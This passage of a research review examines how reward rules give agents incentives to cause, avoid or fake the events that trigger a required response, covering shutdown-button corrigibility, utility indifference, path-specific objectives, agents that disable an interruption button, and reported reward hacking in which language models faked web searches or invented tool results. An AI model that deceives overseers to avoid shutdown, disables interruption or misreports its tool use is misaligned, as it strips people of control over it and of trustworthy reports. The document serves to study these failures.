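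The do-nothing comparison is much harder to make, because nobody can observe the shift that didn't happen. Krakovna and colleagues gave their agents a perfect model of each grid world and left doing without one to later work. Williams and colleagues found that a simulation can be far off even when it starts from real records. Their replays predicted that one form of reward hacking would appear in 1.7 of every 100,000 replies from a new model. The rate in actual use was 35.2, about 21 times as high, and they attribute the error mainly to differences between the replay environment and the real one. A designer who rewarded a robot based on a simulated office could be just as wrong about how many messes it had caused.

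For requests, the designer can replace the simulation with an experiment. On randomly chosen quiet days, the robot answers requests but offers nothing. If the patient makes 4 requests on a quiet day and 10 on an ordinary one, the designer can give 0.4 of the usual reward for each request on ordinary days. She only needs to count requests and control when the robot speaks. She has to keep updating the 0.4, because otherwise a robot that raised the ordinary-day count to 20 would double its reward. And if the patient has come to rely on the offers, she will make fewer requests on quiet days than she would have if the robot had never offered anything.

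## The case for paying the same whether or not the trigger occurs

A designer can make the robot indifferent to whether a mess occurs, without finding out who caused each one. If the robot expects to earn as much on a shift with a mess as on a shift without one, tipping the bucket or locking the door only wastes effort. A credit rule with this property sets w1 − w0 to zero in the earlier gain formulas.

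Most research on indifference concerns a different trigger, the pressing of a shutdown button.

### The shutdown button

In *Utility indifference*, Armstrong (2010) imagined a person with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the first sign of defection. An AI that wanted to survive could take control of the explosives, the detonator or the person. Armstrong proposed making the AI indifferent to whether the explosives went off.

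*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) models the idea formally. The agent acts, the programmers either press a button or don't, and the agent acts again. If they don't press it, the agent is rewarded for its ordinary goals. If they do, the agent gets a reward of c for shutting down and less for anything else, so it will shut down. But c also affects the agent's first action, before the programmers decide whether to press the button.

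Suppose the agent can make a press less likely by deceiving the programmers, though this slightly sets back its ordinary goals. Soares and colleagues prove that it will deceive them if c is low enough, and that it will accept a similar loss to make a press more likely if c is high enough. In the second case, an agent that can't reach its own button might do something harmful so that the programmers press it.

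Soares and colleagues object to penalising the agent for interfering with the button, because the agent would still have a reason to search for a kind of interference that the penalty doesn't cover. They compare the penalty to adding a cooling element to a toaster that burns bread, to counteract the heating coil. They would rather build an agent that has no reason to interfere.

According to *A Pedagogical Guide to Corrigibility*, these results follow from expected utility maximisation and don't depend on anything special about shutdown. They should therefore apply to messes too. Under the plain requirement, the cleaning robot expected 1 from a quiet shift and 0.8 from a shift with a mess. If the designer lowers the payment for a quiet shift to 0.8, then w0 = w1 = 0.8, and the robot loses 0.1 by tipping the bucket and 0.05 by locking the door. It still has a reason to clean, because ignoring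 a mess earns nothing.

The payment can be anywhere within a range, like the earlier penalty for each mess. Soares and colleagues note that a value close to the right one may be enough if interfering costs the agent a lot. With the robot's costs and a mess on one shift in five, any payment between 0.7 and 1.05 works. Below 0.7, the robot gains by waiting until the end of a quiet shift and tipping the bucket, and above 1.05, it gains by locking the door. If messes occurred on four shifts in five, the upper limit would fall to about 0.86. If Thorstad is right that an agent might have its own reasons not to thwart a request, the range would be wider.

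### Keeping the two sides equal

A payment that makes an agent indifferent to shutdown can stop doing so when the agent's circumstances change. Soares and colleagues give the example of an agent that starts out indifferent and then wins the lottery. It can now achieve much more by staying on, so it has a reason to prevent the shutdown button from being pressed.

The cleaning robot has the same problem if its brush wears out and its success rate falls from 90% to 60%. A mess is then worth 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 to it, while a quiet shift still earns it 0.8, which is 0.3 more. The robot therefore gains 0.2 × 0.3 − 0.05 = 0.01 by locking the door.

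Soares and colleagues therefore adapt a method of Armstrong's that recalculates the compensation for each action the agent might take. Whenever somebody presses the button, the agent receives an extra amount

f(a) = E[ordinary reward | no press, a] − E[shutdown reward | press, a],

where a is the agent's first action and E means the expected value. The first term pays the agent for what it would have earned without the press. The second takes away what it expects to earn by shutting down. For the robot, f is 0 with a good brush and 0.3 with a worn one, so both kinds of shift are worth 0.8 in either case. Since f depends only on what the agent did before the press, it doesn't affect the agent's choice afterwards, and the agent still shuts down.

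Soares and colleagues prove that an agent with this reward won't give up any of its ordinary reward just to change the chance of a press. Designers want this property, but it also causes most of the method's problems.

### A robot that hands out wristbands

*'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) describes a robot that causes its own trigger. At the entrance to a concert, the robot gives wristbands to people old enough to drink, and it later serves drinks at the bar. Having a wristband is the trigger, and serving a drink is the response.

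Half of the people who arrive are old enough, and the robot can tell by appearance two times in three. It loses 1 each time it asks for identification. A human checks one person in a hundred, and the robot loses 1 if it got that person's wristband wrong. At the bar, it earns 1 for serving somebody with a wristband and loses 1 for serving somebody without one.

Each reward works well by itself. At the entrance, the robot does best by giving wristbands only to people who look old enough, and at the bar by serving only people with wristbands. But when the robot maximises the sum of the two rewards, it gives everybody a wristband. Its average reward is then 0.99 per person, compared with about 0.50 if it goes by appearance.

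Armstrong and O'Rourke examine several ways to remove this incentive. One is to replace the event "this person has a wristband" with "this person would have had a wristband if the robot had always asked for identification". The robot can't change whether the second event is true, so it gives wristbands and drinks only to people it believes are old enough. It doesn't have to actually ask everyone for identification, which would earn it −1 per person on average.

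A disadvantage of this method is that the real wristband no longer controls the robot. If a manager cut the wristband off a drunk customer, the robot would still have a reason to serve him. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore don't recommend the method when people need to use the event to control the agent.

Another method counts only drinks served to people whom a human has checked, with 1 for an adult and −1 for a minor. The robot can never be sure that nobody checked a particular customer, so it treats every drink as one that might count. The method resembles staging messes and scoring only those. The expected reward for serving a customer who wears a wristband and looks old enough is only 2/299. That is enough for a perfect maximiser, but an agent that learns by trial and error might need many evenings to learn from it.

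A designer can also make an agent act as if some event were impossible by giving it a constant reward whenever the event occurs. For example, if an agent earns the same amount on heads whatever it bets, it will bet as though the coin always lands tails. This method would be a mistake for the cleaning robot, which would have no reason to clean if it earned a constant reward on every shift with a mess. The method also works only for events the agent can't influence.

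Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest a single corrective payment when a robot changes jobs. When the robot moves from the entrance to the bar, the payment cancels what it expects to earn from drinks, so it gains nothing by giving out extra wristbands. At the bar, it still serves anybody who has a wristband.

The same compensation could work for a robot that delivers post until somebody spills something, then switches to cleaning. If it gives up deliveries worth 3 and expects 0.8 from cleaning, it receives the difference, 2.2, when the spill happens.

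These methods need accurate estimates of what the agent expects. Armstrong and O'Rourke assume that the agent knows how its world works, and they advise designers to use the agent's own model to calculate the payments where that model is wrong. They also warn that the corrective payment is not stable, because the agent would neither gain nor lose by deleting it.

### Choosing which parent to ask

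The wristband robot knows its reward and changes the event that the reward depends on. An agent that learns from people what its reward should be can instead influence what it learns. In *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) give the example of a child who asks one parent, whose answer settles the question, which career to follow. Success as a banker is worth 10 and success as a doctor is worth 1. The child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father will say "doctor".

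A child who wants as much reward as possible asks the mother. If asking her lowers the reward by 1 whichever career the child follows, the child still asks her, because 10 − 1 = 9 is more than the 1 that comes from asking the father. But asking the father would have scored higher by the standard of either career (10 instead of 9 for a banker, and 1 instead of 0 for a doctor), so the child accepts a certain loss in order to choose the standard.

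Armstrong and colleagues also trained agents on a small grid with a parent on either side, money to the north and a stethoscope to the south. When both parents would say "doctor", the agent learned not to ask, which is trigger avoidance with the parent's answer as the trigger. An agent that hadn't asked counted each career as equally likely, so it expected 0.5 × 10 − 0.1 = 4.9 from going straight to the money, where 0.1 is the penalty for one step. Judged by the answer either parent would have given, it earned −0.1, when it could have earned 0.9 by fetching the stethoscope.

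Armstrong and colleagues define two conditions that rule out such behaviour to different degrees. A learning process is unriggable if the agent's policy can't change the reward function it will end up with on average. It is uninfluenceable if facts about the world settle the reward function and the agent can only discover them. The second condition implies the first. An agent with an unriggable process never accepts a sure loss like the child's, but it can still manipulate the learning process.

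For example, suppose a coin decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent is meant to win. Before the toss, the agent can swap the goals so that it is rewarded if its opponent wins. The chance that its goal is a win for white is one half either way, so the process is unriggable. The agent makes the swap because losing on purpose is much easier than winning. A cleaning robot would do something similar if it kept out one painter for every cup of water it spilled. The number of messes would stay the same, but they would be easier to clean.

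A designer can make any learning process uninfluenceable by using a counterfactual. Armstrong and colleagues compare three instructions about a reward written on a piece of paper in an envelope. An agent that must follow what somebody wrote an hour ago can only read it, while one that must follow whatever is there in an hour can write its own. If the agent must follow what would have been there in an hour had nobody switched it on, it gains nothing by writing its own.

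This approach reduces flexibility. A process that people can modify while the agent works will almost certainly be riggable, according to Armstrong and colleagues, so the designer has to settle a great deal in advance.

### Following the arrows from action to reward

A diagram can show where such incentives might arise before anyone has estimated the payments. In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) use causal influence diagrams, in which arrows run from causes to effects and the nodes include the agent's decision and its reward. An agent has an instrumental control incentive over a variable if it could change its reward by influencing that variable. They prove that a diagram allows such an incentive exactly when a path of arrows runs from the decision, through the variable, to the reward.

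The cleaning robot's diagram starts with its decision to tip the bucket, lock the door or do neither. An arrow runs from this decision to whether a mess appears, which also depends on the visitors. A second arrow runs from the mess to whether the robot cleans, and a third from there to the reward. The decision also has an arrow straight to the reward, because interfering takes effort. The test flags the mess because it lies on a path from the decision to the reward.

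Every credit rule discussed so far, including the score for a clean floor, has this path if the robot can affect messes. If only the trainer makes messes, the arrow from the decision to the mess disappears, and so does the path. A designer could instead remove the arrows that leave the mess, for example by rewarding the robot for mopping every hour. But the robot would then mop even when there was nothing to clean, like the arbiter that granted requests nobody had made.

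Indifference leaves all the arrows in the diagram in place and chooses payments that cancel. The diagram can't show that they cancel because it contains no quantities. As Everitt and colleagues point out, the test can't compare the strength of incentives, and the designer has to know the causal relationships to draw the diagram. The test also doesn't distinguish a robot with an incentive to make messes from one with an incentive to prevent them. It doesn't measure intention either, which *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) links to an agent's reasons for choosing its policy, although incentives and intentions both require the same kind of path.

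### Ignoring one path

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) proposes cutting the path only in the calculation of the agent's reward. The agent can still affect the variable, but training scores each action as though the variable had developed as it would under some default behaviour.

In one example, an agent wants to reach an ice-cream cone before it melts. The long way gives a reward of 1 and the short way gives 10, but a person is blocking the short way. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and gets 10. An agent with a path-specific objective evaluates the short way as though the person were still there, so it takes the long way. If the person falls into the river for some other reason, this agent takes the short way.

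The designer would score the cleaning robot's first decision as if the chance of a mess were fixed at 0.2. The table compares this with the earlier fix, which rewarded the robot only if a mess occurred and the robot cleaned it up, and with a payment of 0.8 for a shift with no mess.

| What the robot does | Mess required, ordinary scoring | Mess required, chance of a mess held at 0.2 | 0.8 for a quiet shift |
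|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.80 |
| Tips the bucket | 0.70 | 0.06 | 0.70 |
| Locks the door | −0.05 | 0.11 | 0.75 |

Holding the chance of a mess fixed removes the robot's incentive to make messes even though a mess is worth 0.8 more to it than a quiet shift, so the designer doesn't need to make the two equal. She also has more room for error. If messes really occur on one shift in twenty, the robot will prepare for too many of them, but it still gains nothing by causing or preventing one, whereas a wrong compensation payment can give it a reason to do either.

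It is hard to work out how the variable would have developed. Farquhar and colleagues report that, beyond a single step, experiments can't in general identify the effects that the method needs. The designer has to simulate the whole system under a default policy, use a rule for how the variable usually changes, or treat it as fixed. These estimates can be inaccurate, but each removes the incentive as long as it doesn't depend on what the agent does.

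### Making a mess on slow days

Compensation can also give an agent a new reason to cause the trigger. In an example from Soares and colleagues, an agent gets 10 if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. If a button is pressed, its compensation equals what it expects to get when the button is not pressed. If the agent only watches the coin, that amount is 5. But if it builds a device that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails, the button stays unpressed only on heads, so the expected amount, and with it the compensation, rises to 10.

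A robot that delivers post could also raise its pay by tipping over its bucket. Suppose it earns 10 on busy days and nothing on slow ones, and a day with a mess pays the average of its days without one. If it tips the bucket on every slow day, its only days without a mess are busy ones, so that average is 10 and it earns 10 every day.

When a mess occurs, the designer should ask what the robot would have earned that same day without the mess, rather than what it earns on days when no mess occurs. If there was no post, it would have earned nothing. Soares and colleagues suggested that this kind of counterfactual reasoning might solve the problem, but left the details to later work.

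### Who checks the alarm?

An indifferent agent may also stop maintaining whatever lets it respond to the trigger. Soares and colleagues describe an agent that writes the software for heavy machinery on a construction site. It could make the machines stop when somebody presses the shutdown button, but it won't accept even a slight inconvenience to do so, because it is compensated for any loss it would suffer if the button were pressed.

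Suppose that the cleaning robot detects messes with a camera, that checking the camera each morning costs 0.01, and that an unchecked camera fails. Without the camera, the robot would miss every mess, so w1 would fall from 0.8 to 0. If the designer pays a fixed 0.8 for quiet shifts and no compensation, skipping the check costs the robot 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. But if she recalculates the compensation, f rises from 0 to 0.8, so the robot loses nothing when the camera fails and saves 0.01 by skipping the check. Recalculating keeps the payment right when the robot's abilities change, which a fixed payment does not, but it removes the robot's reason to maintain the camera.

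The LessWrong page *Utility indifference* traces the flaw to the minus sign in the compensation formula, which gives the agent more compensation the worse it expects to do after the trigger.

*Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) compares this method with causal indifference (Taylor, 2016). A causally indifferent agent plans for worlds where someone gives the instruction and worlds where no one does, but ignores its own influence on which occurs. Because it plans for both, it has a reason to prepare. A robot that gives a mess a fixed weight of 0.2 loses 0.16 if its camera fails, so it gives up the 0.01 to prepare, and it still gains nothing by tipping the bucket. The paper treats the method as a special case of a path-specific objective.

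They also point out that a causally indifferent agent has no reason to inform the person who instructs it. Suppose that a health care robot can find lost glasses, but its patient doesn't know this and never asks. A causally indifferent robot has no reason to pester her for requests, but it also has no reason to tell her what it can do.

Carey and Everitt propose an algorithm that deals with this by adding constraints. The agent must obey shutdown requests, and shutting it down must be harmless, so that it can't avoid requests by making itself indispensable. It must also ensure that the person requests shutdown whenever letting it continue would be worse. Applying these constraints exactly would require knowing what the person really values, and Carey and Everitt admit that a designer who knew this could simply build an agent to pursue those values. They discuss methods that might approximate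 the constraints, such as training agents to explain the consequences of their plans.

### Carelessness

A robot with no reason to cause messes may still cause them by accident. Suppose that carrying a full bucket between rooms saves the cleaning robot 0.01 of effort per shift but raises the chance of a mess from 0.2 to 0.5. Under the plain requirement, it would expect to lose 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06 from the extra messes, so it would fill the bucket halfway. If quiet shifts and shifts with a mess are both worth 0.8, it carries the full bucket. It also does so if the calculation holds the chance of a mess at 0.2.

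Farquhar and colleagues found something similar in a simulated recommendation system whose users grew fonder of whatever topics it showed them. A path-specific objective made users' preferences drift more slowly than ordinary training did, but it didn't stop the drift, and even random recommendations caused some. The method is safe only if the variable is what Farquhar and colleagues call stable, meaning that side effects on it are unlikely to be bad.

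Paying slightly less when there is a mess may be enough to make the robot careful. If the designer pays 0.8 for a quiet shift and deducts 0.1 for a mess, the full bucket lowers the robot's expected pay by 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03 and saves it only 0.01. Locking the door avoids an expected loss of 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02 but costs 0.05, so the robot leaves it open. This works only while locking the door costs the robot more than 0.02.

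Farquhar and colleagues intend their method for what they call delicate variables, which are hard to define a reward for and easy to manipulate. Their examples include a person's political beliefs. A patient's requests seem to fit too, since it is hard to say how many she ought to make and easy for a robot to prompt more. Spills fit less well, because a robot indifferent to them has no reason to put a mat by the door in wet weather.

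### Wanting the button pressed

Thornley describes the shutdown problem as designing an agent that shuts down when somebody presses the button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. *Shutdown-seeking AI* (Goldstein 2024) drops the requirement that the agent not cause the press, and proposes an agent that wants to be shut down. If such an agent can reach its own button, it presses the button and does nothing else. If it becomes capable of escaping human control, it uses that ability to shut itself down, which also warns its developers about what it can do.

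The proposal deliberately sets w1 greater than w0, even though the agent will then cause the trigger. Goldstein considers the objection that such an agent would manipulate people into shutting it down and argues that the problem is not so serious. The proposal depends on the trigger being harmless when the agent causes it directly. A button within the agent's reach meets that condition, but a fire doesn't.

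## What trained agents and paid firms have done

An agent that seeks its own shutdown is still only a proposal. But researchers have trained agents on response requirements and recorded what happened to the trigger, and a carbon market once paid factories to respond to a trigger they could produce themselves. The evidence ranges in quality from experiments with 50 trained agents per condition to stories without figures.

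### Measuring how often a rule holds vacuously

Bacchiani measured how often trained agents satisfied a rule without exercising it. He looked only at runs that met the full specification. For each one, he replaced the response with false and checked whether the run still passed, as verification engineers do when they test a system for vacuity. In FrozenLake, where an agent that steps on "act" must later visit "reset", this turns the rule into a ban on "act", so a successful run is vacuous if it never touched that square. The vacuity score of a policy is

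V = 1 − Pr(the run needed the response | the run met the specification).

An agent that always crosses "act" and then "reset" scores 0, and one that always takes the other route scores 1. Suppose the cleaning robot works in an office that has a mess on one shift in five, causes none itself, and cleans up 90% of the time. It would succeed on 98 shifts in 100, and 80 of those would have no mess, so it would score about 0.82.

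A high score may only mean that the agent had no alternative. Bacchiani therefore calculated the lowest score a successful policy could reach, which for FrozenLake is 0. He then compared each agent with other agents that satisfied the specification about as often and earned about as much from the task. An agent's excess vacuity is its score minus the average score of those other agents.

He trained 50 agents under each of three reward rules. One rewarded only the task, whether or not the specification held. Another gave a single reward at the end if the specification held. The third added potentials that grew as the run came closer to satisfying the specification.

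| Reward rule | Mean excess vacuity | 95% interval | Agents that avoided "act" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task only | −0.073 | −0.190 to 0.033 | 28 of 49 |
| Single reward at the end | +0.237 | 0.145 to 0.325 | 44 of 50 |
| Single reward plus potentials | −0.165 | −0.270 to −0.060 | 24 of 50 |

The last column is calculated from the published averages, assuming that each agent always takes the same route. Under that assumption, the counts reproduce all three averages to three decimal places. One of the task-only agents never satisfied the specification, so it has no score.

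More than half of the agents that had no information about the rule avoided "act" anyway, because the other route is just as short. The reward therefore did not cause all 44 cases of avoidance in the second row. A fairer estimate of its effect is the difference between 88% and 57%, about 31 percentage points.

That gap is still interesting because all of these reward rules make both routes optimal. Agents had nothing to gain by avoiding the trigger, yet a single reward at the end made them more likely to avoid it. This may be because an agent exploring at random often steps on "act" and then runs out of time before it reaches "reset". If it learns the result only at the end, it may associate "act" with failure before it discovers that it could have recovered. Potentials would give it feedback sooner, and in this experiment they roughly halved the share of agents that avoided the trigger.

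Bacchiani repeated the experiment with rewards ten times larger and ten times smaller, another learning method, and different learning settings. These checks make a fluke unlikely, but the result concerns only one rule on one small map. In a second world, where agents could collect coffee and mail in either order, he found no reliable difference between the reward rules.

### Agents that never met the trigger

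The second test problem, Taxi, shows how easily vacuity can look like avoidance. The agent must pick up a passenger and drop them off within 22 steps. Bacchiani added a rule that a taxi with a maintenance warning must later visit a maintenance location, and he trained five agents under each reward rule. Every agent delivered its passenger, and none triggered a warning.

All 15 agents appeared to avoid maintenance, including the five that earned reward only for the delivery and had nothing to gain by avoiding it. Bacchiani says the environment caused this result and warns engineers not to attribute it to the learner. The Taxi runs are therefore not evidence of trigger avoidance.

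In another experiment, the environment made the trigger unavoidable. A controller had to keep the water in a tank between two levels, and whenever it opened or closed a valve, it had to leave the valve that way for a few steps. The water can't stay between those levels unless the controller keeps switching the valve, so the agents that learned from the specification triggered the rule in all of their successful runs.

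### A button that prevents interruption

The clearest evidence of agents avoiding a trigger comes from Safe Interruptibility, one of several test environments that DeepMind researchers designed to expose common failures. The agent earns reward for reaching a goal and may be interrupted on the way, but it can press a button that disables the interruption. The interruption is the trigger, so pressing the button avoids it.

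When Bacchiani rewarded agents only for the task, 47 of 50 pressed the button. He also trained 100 agents, 50 with a single reward and 50 with potentials, on a specification that required them to reach the goal and never press the button. None pressed it, although without pressing it they could satisfy the specification only half of the time.

This demonstrates avoidance, at least on a small scale. The agents gained by preventing the interruption, as the formula for preventing a trigger predicts, and nearly all of them learned to do so. Banning the button stopped them because a world this small has few ways to prevent an interruption, so the designer could identify the one that mattered. Soares and colleagues objected to penalties of this kind because a capable agent might find a way to interfere that nobody had listed.

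Two other worlds test whether agents learn the response when they can't prevent the trigger. In Absent Supervisor, the agent must refrain from a punishable action when nobody is watching. The agent can't affect whether the supervisor is present, so the absence is an outside trigger. Agents with the task reward and agents with a single reward at the end both satisfied the specification only half of the time. All 50 agents with potentials satisfied it every time. In a larger grid, an agent that came close to a moving enemy had to get away from it later. None of the 11 agents with a single reward at the end learned to satisfy the whole specification, even after two million episodes, while all 11 with potentials did. As in the experiment with failing tools, some agents encountered the trigger but did not learn the response.

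### Agents told to set off the trigger

None of these experiments rewarded agents for causing a trigger. Bacchiani came closest, in an experiment meant to test whether a clause in a specification influences what agents learn. The obvious test, weakening the clause and comparing newly trained agents, may fail because he had proved that the two versions can share a best policy.

He therefore compared two contradictory objectives on the same FrozenLake map, one requiring the agent to visit "act" and the other forbidding it. He trained 50 agents on each, and every agent learned its objective. He measured how differently the two groups moved with a statistic that is 0 when both spend their time in the same places. It was 0.618, compared with a threshold of 0.026 for differences that random variation between runs could explain.

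Agents that earn reward only if the trigger occurs learn to set it off reliably. In the earlier formulas, p is 0 because the square never activates by itself, and k is 0 because the route through it is no longer than the other. With w1 = 1 and w0 = 0, the gain from causing the trigger is 1, the largest possible for a reward of 1, so the experiment demonstrates the easiest possible case.

The experiment does not demonstrate harm. Stepping on "act" damages nothing, and the designer asked for that behavior. A tipped bucket is a problem because the designer wanted messes to occur only by accident, and nothing in FrozenLake corresponds to that preference. The agents also didn't have to give anything up to reach the trigger, so the experiment doesn't measure how much they would have given up.

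The experiments were also limited in scale. The agents kept a table with an entry for every situation they could meet, and Bacchiani chose worlds small enough to compute the best policy exactly. He expects the method could work for neural networks and continuous control, but only if sampled estimates replaced the exact scores.

If two agents do equally well but one is more vacuous, he advises engineers to prefer the agent that exercises the rule, or retrain towards it, and to add tests that force the trigger to occur. Forcing the trigger is safe because it makes the trigger an outside one, but retraining towards a low vacuity score may not be. Suppose the cleaning robot succeeds on 98% of messes. If it leaves things alone, it satisfies its requirement on 99.6% of shifts and has a vacuity score of 0.80. If it tips its bucket on every quiet shift, it satisfies the requirement on 98% of shifts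 and has a score of 0. These satisfaction rates are within the 0.02 margin that Bacchiani uses to match agents. If tipping the bucket carries little penalty, an engineer who went by the scores alone would choose the robot that makes messes.

### A search that never happened

Some of the evidence about language models comes from ordinary use. Williams and colleagues at OpenAI describe a behaviour they call calculator hacking, which first appeared in the company's GPT-5.1 model in November 2025. The model used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had searched for something.

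The replays underestimated the frequency of one form of reward hacking, calculator hacking. In real ChatGPT conversations, its rate rose from 11.0 in every 100,000 replies from GPT-5.2 to 35.2 from GPT-5.4, or about one reply in 2,800. Another model labelled the replies and had access to the reasoning behind them. Some related behaviours were much more common. GPT-5.4 misstated or invented a tool's result in 206.8 of every 100,000 replies.

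An earlier OpenAI post, *Sidestepping evaluation awareness and anticipating misalignment with production evaluations* (2025), traced calculator hacking to a training bug that rewarded superficial use of the web tool. We can describe this as a credit rule in which the trigger is a question that needs a search and the response is the search. The bug rewarded something that looked like a search, whether or not the question needed one.

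The model did nothing to make users ask questions that needed a search, so this is not trigger manufacture. It is closer to faking, because the model opened the browser for a sum as if the sum called for a search. But it mainly faked the response, like the robot described by Amodei and colleagues that poured bleach down the drain. A reward for visible effort would encourage both kinds of faking, since neither the need for the work nor its result affects the score.

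The counts show that the behaviour occurred outside the laboratory. The explanation is less certain, because it rests on OpenAI's own account, and OpenAI has not published an experiment in which it removed the bug and retrained the model. A bug in GPT-5.1's training also doesn't by itself explain why the rate was three times as high in GPT-5.4 as in GPT-5.2.

Williams and colleagues also track "confirmation hacking", in which a model asks for needless confirmation instead of finishing the task. This is closer to a solicited trigger, but they report no figures linking it to a reward for answering more requests.

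### Mistakes made in order to correct them

Training a model to correct its own mistakes gives it a more direct opportunity to cause the triggering event, which is a wrong first attempt. If the model earns credit for a better second attempt, it could gain by getting the first one wrong on purpose.

Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, offered credit of exactly this kind. Their method, SCoRe, asks a model to solve a problem and then tells it that there might be an error and asks it to try again. Let r1 and r2 be 1 if the first and second attempts are right and 0 if they are wrong. The second attempt earns r2 plus a bonus of

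α(r2 − r1),

with α set to 10. The table shows what this rule gives each pair of attempts.

| First attempt | Second attempt | Reward credited to the first | Reward credited to the second | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Wrong | Right | 0 | 11 | 11 |
| Right | Wrong | 1 | −10 | −9 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A model would maximise its total by writing a wrong answer and then correcting it. The incentive to do this is large, because giving the right answer both times earns only 2. It is similar to the incentive that led the robot to tip over its bucket.

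Kumar and colleagues mention in an appendix that they trained each attempt only on its own immediate reward, which prevents this. The first attempt earned 1 for being right and 0 for being wrong, and the bonus had no effect on how the model learned to write that attempt. The model could still affect the bonus through its first attempt, but the training signal left out that path, much as a path-specific objective would.

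The protection depends on the settings. Suppose that the first attempt also received credit for the second, discounted by γ. A model that is sure to get the second attempt right would then value a right first attempt at 1 + γ and a wrong one at γ(1 + α). The wrong one is worth more whenever

γα > 1.

Kumar and colleagues also tried a discount of γ = 0.8 with a bonus of α = 1. The discounted bonus is then 0.8, and an honest attempt is still worth more than a deliberate mistake. With their usual bonus of 10, the same discount would give 8, making a deliberate mistake worth 8.8 and an honest attempt 1.8.

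The bonus resembles the potential-based reward of Ng, Harada and Russell, but it leaves out the reward for the first attempt. If that reward were included, with a potential of 10 for a right answer and 0 for a blank page, a right first attempt would earn 10, and the second attempt would earn the difference between the two attempts' potentials. The model could then gain nothing overall by starting from a mistake. But the extra reward would also strengthen the incentive to get the first attempt right and leave it alone, which was the behaviour SCoRe was meant to overcome.

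Kumar and colleagues worried about the opposite of manufactured mistakes. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, their models learned to write the best first answer they could and then hardly change it. The researchers point out that this strategy and real self-correction can do equally well on the training problems, but only self-correction carries over to new ones. Their method therefore starts by training the second attempt while a penalty keeps the first close to what the original model would have written. The penalty also makes it harder for the model to learn to make deliberate mistakes at that stage, although the researchers did not introduce it for that purpose.

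If a model were spoiling its first attempts, its first-attempt accuracy should fall. On a set of competition mathematics problems, Gemini 1.5 Flash got 52.6% right at the first attempt before training and 60.0% after it. Training without the bonus also gave 60.0%. On a set of programming problems, first-attempt accuracy for Gemini 1.0 Pro fell from 53.7% to 52.4%, a difference of two problems out of 164. These results show no sign of deliberate mistakes, but they could miss a small effect. The mathematics results cover only 500 problems, so a model that spoiled one or two answers in a hundred would not stand out from chance. A better test would give a model the same problems with and without the promise of a second attempt and compare the first answers.

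SCoRe reduced false alarms. When told that there might be an error, the untrained model changed a right answer to a wrong one on 15.8% of the mathematics problems, which is 30% of those it had got right. After training, it did so on 1.4% of all the problems. A plausible cause is the heavy penalty for spoiling a right answer, which discourages the model from acting on mistakes that aren't there.

### Later methods, and corrections that correct nothing

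Later methods vary in how much the first attempt can gain from the second. *Self-Correcting Code Generation Using Small Language Models* (2025) adds up the test results of every attempt, so a model cannot earn more by making a deliberate mistake and correcting it than by being right from the start. *MM-ReCoder* (2026), a method for turning pictures of charts into code, first generates several second attempts from one shared first attempt and trains only the second ones. Any mistake in the first attempt has already been made before training rewards the correction, so it works like an outside trigger. A later stage trains both attempts together, and the method can add a reward for improving on the first. If the first attempt shares in that reward, the condition γα > 1 becomes relevant again.

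Other researchers put mistakes into the training data. *S²R* (2025) builds examples that contain up to three wrong solutions, each followed by a check that recognises the mistake, and then a right one. The wrong solutions come from the model's own failures, and harder problems get more of them. Using the model's own failures avoids part of the difficulty that Wu and colleagues had with planted mistakes, but the trainer must still keep the model from learning to write the mistakes.

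In this area, faking the trigger looks more likely than causing it. In *PAG* (2025), a model makes a new attempt only when its own check concludes that the last one was wrong. This prevents pointless revisions, but it also lets the model decide whether the trigger has occurred. If a second attempt brought extra credit, the model could earn it by calling a good answer bad. *Teaching Large Reasoning Models Effective Reflection* (2026), which rewards models for useful reflection, warns that they may become overcautious and sometimes try to correct steps that were already valid. The warning doesn't establish that the reward causes this, since a model that was overcautious but honest would do the same.

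A model can fake a correction even when the mistake is real. *FoE* (2026) inserted prompts that pointed to errors in the reasoning of Qwen3-8B, an open model, and sorted its reactions. When the error was in the model's first solution, the model really corrected it in 67.1% of cases and faked a correction in 32.4%. In later solutions to the same problem, fake corrections rose to 64.2% and refusals to 31.1%, which leaves under 5% for real corrections. The researchers supplied the trigger by inserting the prompts, so the model could fake only its response.

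*First Try Matters* (2025) found that training data full of reflection made models more accurate mainly by improving their first attempts, and did not teach them to recover from mistakes. *Artificial Epanorthosis* (2026) treats phrases such as "wait, that's not right" as partly a stylistic habit, and argues that self-correction is a real ability only when something concrete, such as a test result, supports it. A model that has picked up the phrase may announce mistakes it hasn't made. This evidence is at most suggestive about faked triggers, because a model could copy the habit from training text without any incentive to fake a mistake.

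### Coding agents

A programmer paid for every bug she fixes could write bugs to fix. As of October 2026, there is no well-documented case of a coding agent introducing faults to earn credit for fixing them.

The usual way of training these agents offers one explanation. The trainer supplies a program that already has a fault, so the trigger comes from outside the agent, and the reward depends on whether the final version passes a set of tests. An agent that broke something else first would only make more work for itself. In the loophole that Deng and colleagues studied, a model wrote its own test, so it could fake the result without adding a bug.

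The incentive would be different if a company scored an agent by the number of issues it closed and let the same agent write new code. The agent could then raise its score just by being careless, as the indifferent robot was with its full bucket, without anyone telling it to plant faults. The lack of reported cases is weak evidence that this doesn't happen, because a planted fault and an honest mistake look the same in a program's history. To tell them apart, investigators would need to see the agent's reasoning or compare how many faults it writes when it does and doesn't get credit for fixing them.

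The circling bicycle and the vibrating soccer robot are nearer to manufacture, but the soccer story is an anecdote without figures.

### Factories paid to destroy a waste gas

The best-measured case of manufacturing a triggering event involves people. Factories that make HCFC-22, a refrigerant and raw material for plastics, also produce a small amount of HFC-23, a powerful greenhouse gas, as waste. Under the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, one tonne of HFC-23 counted as 11,700 tonnes of carbon dioxide.

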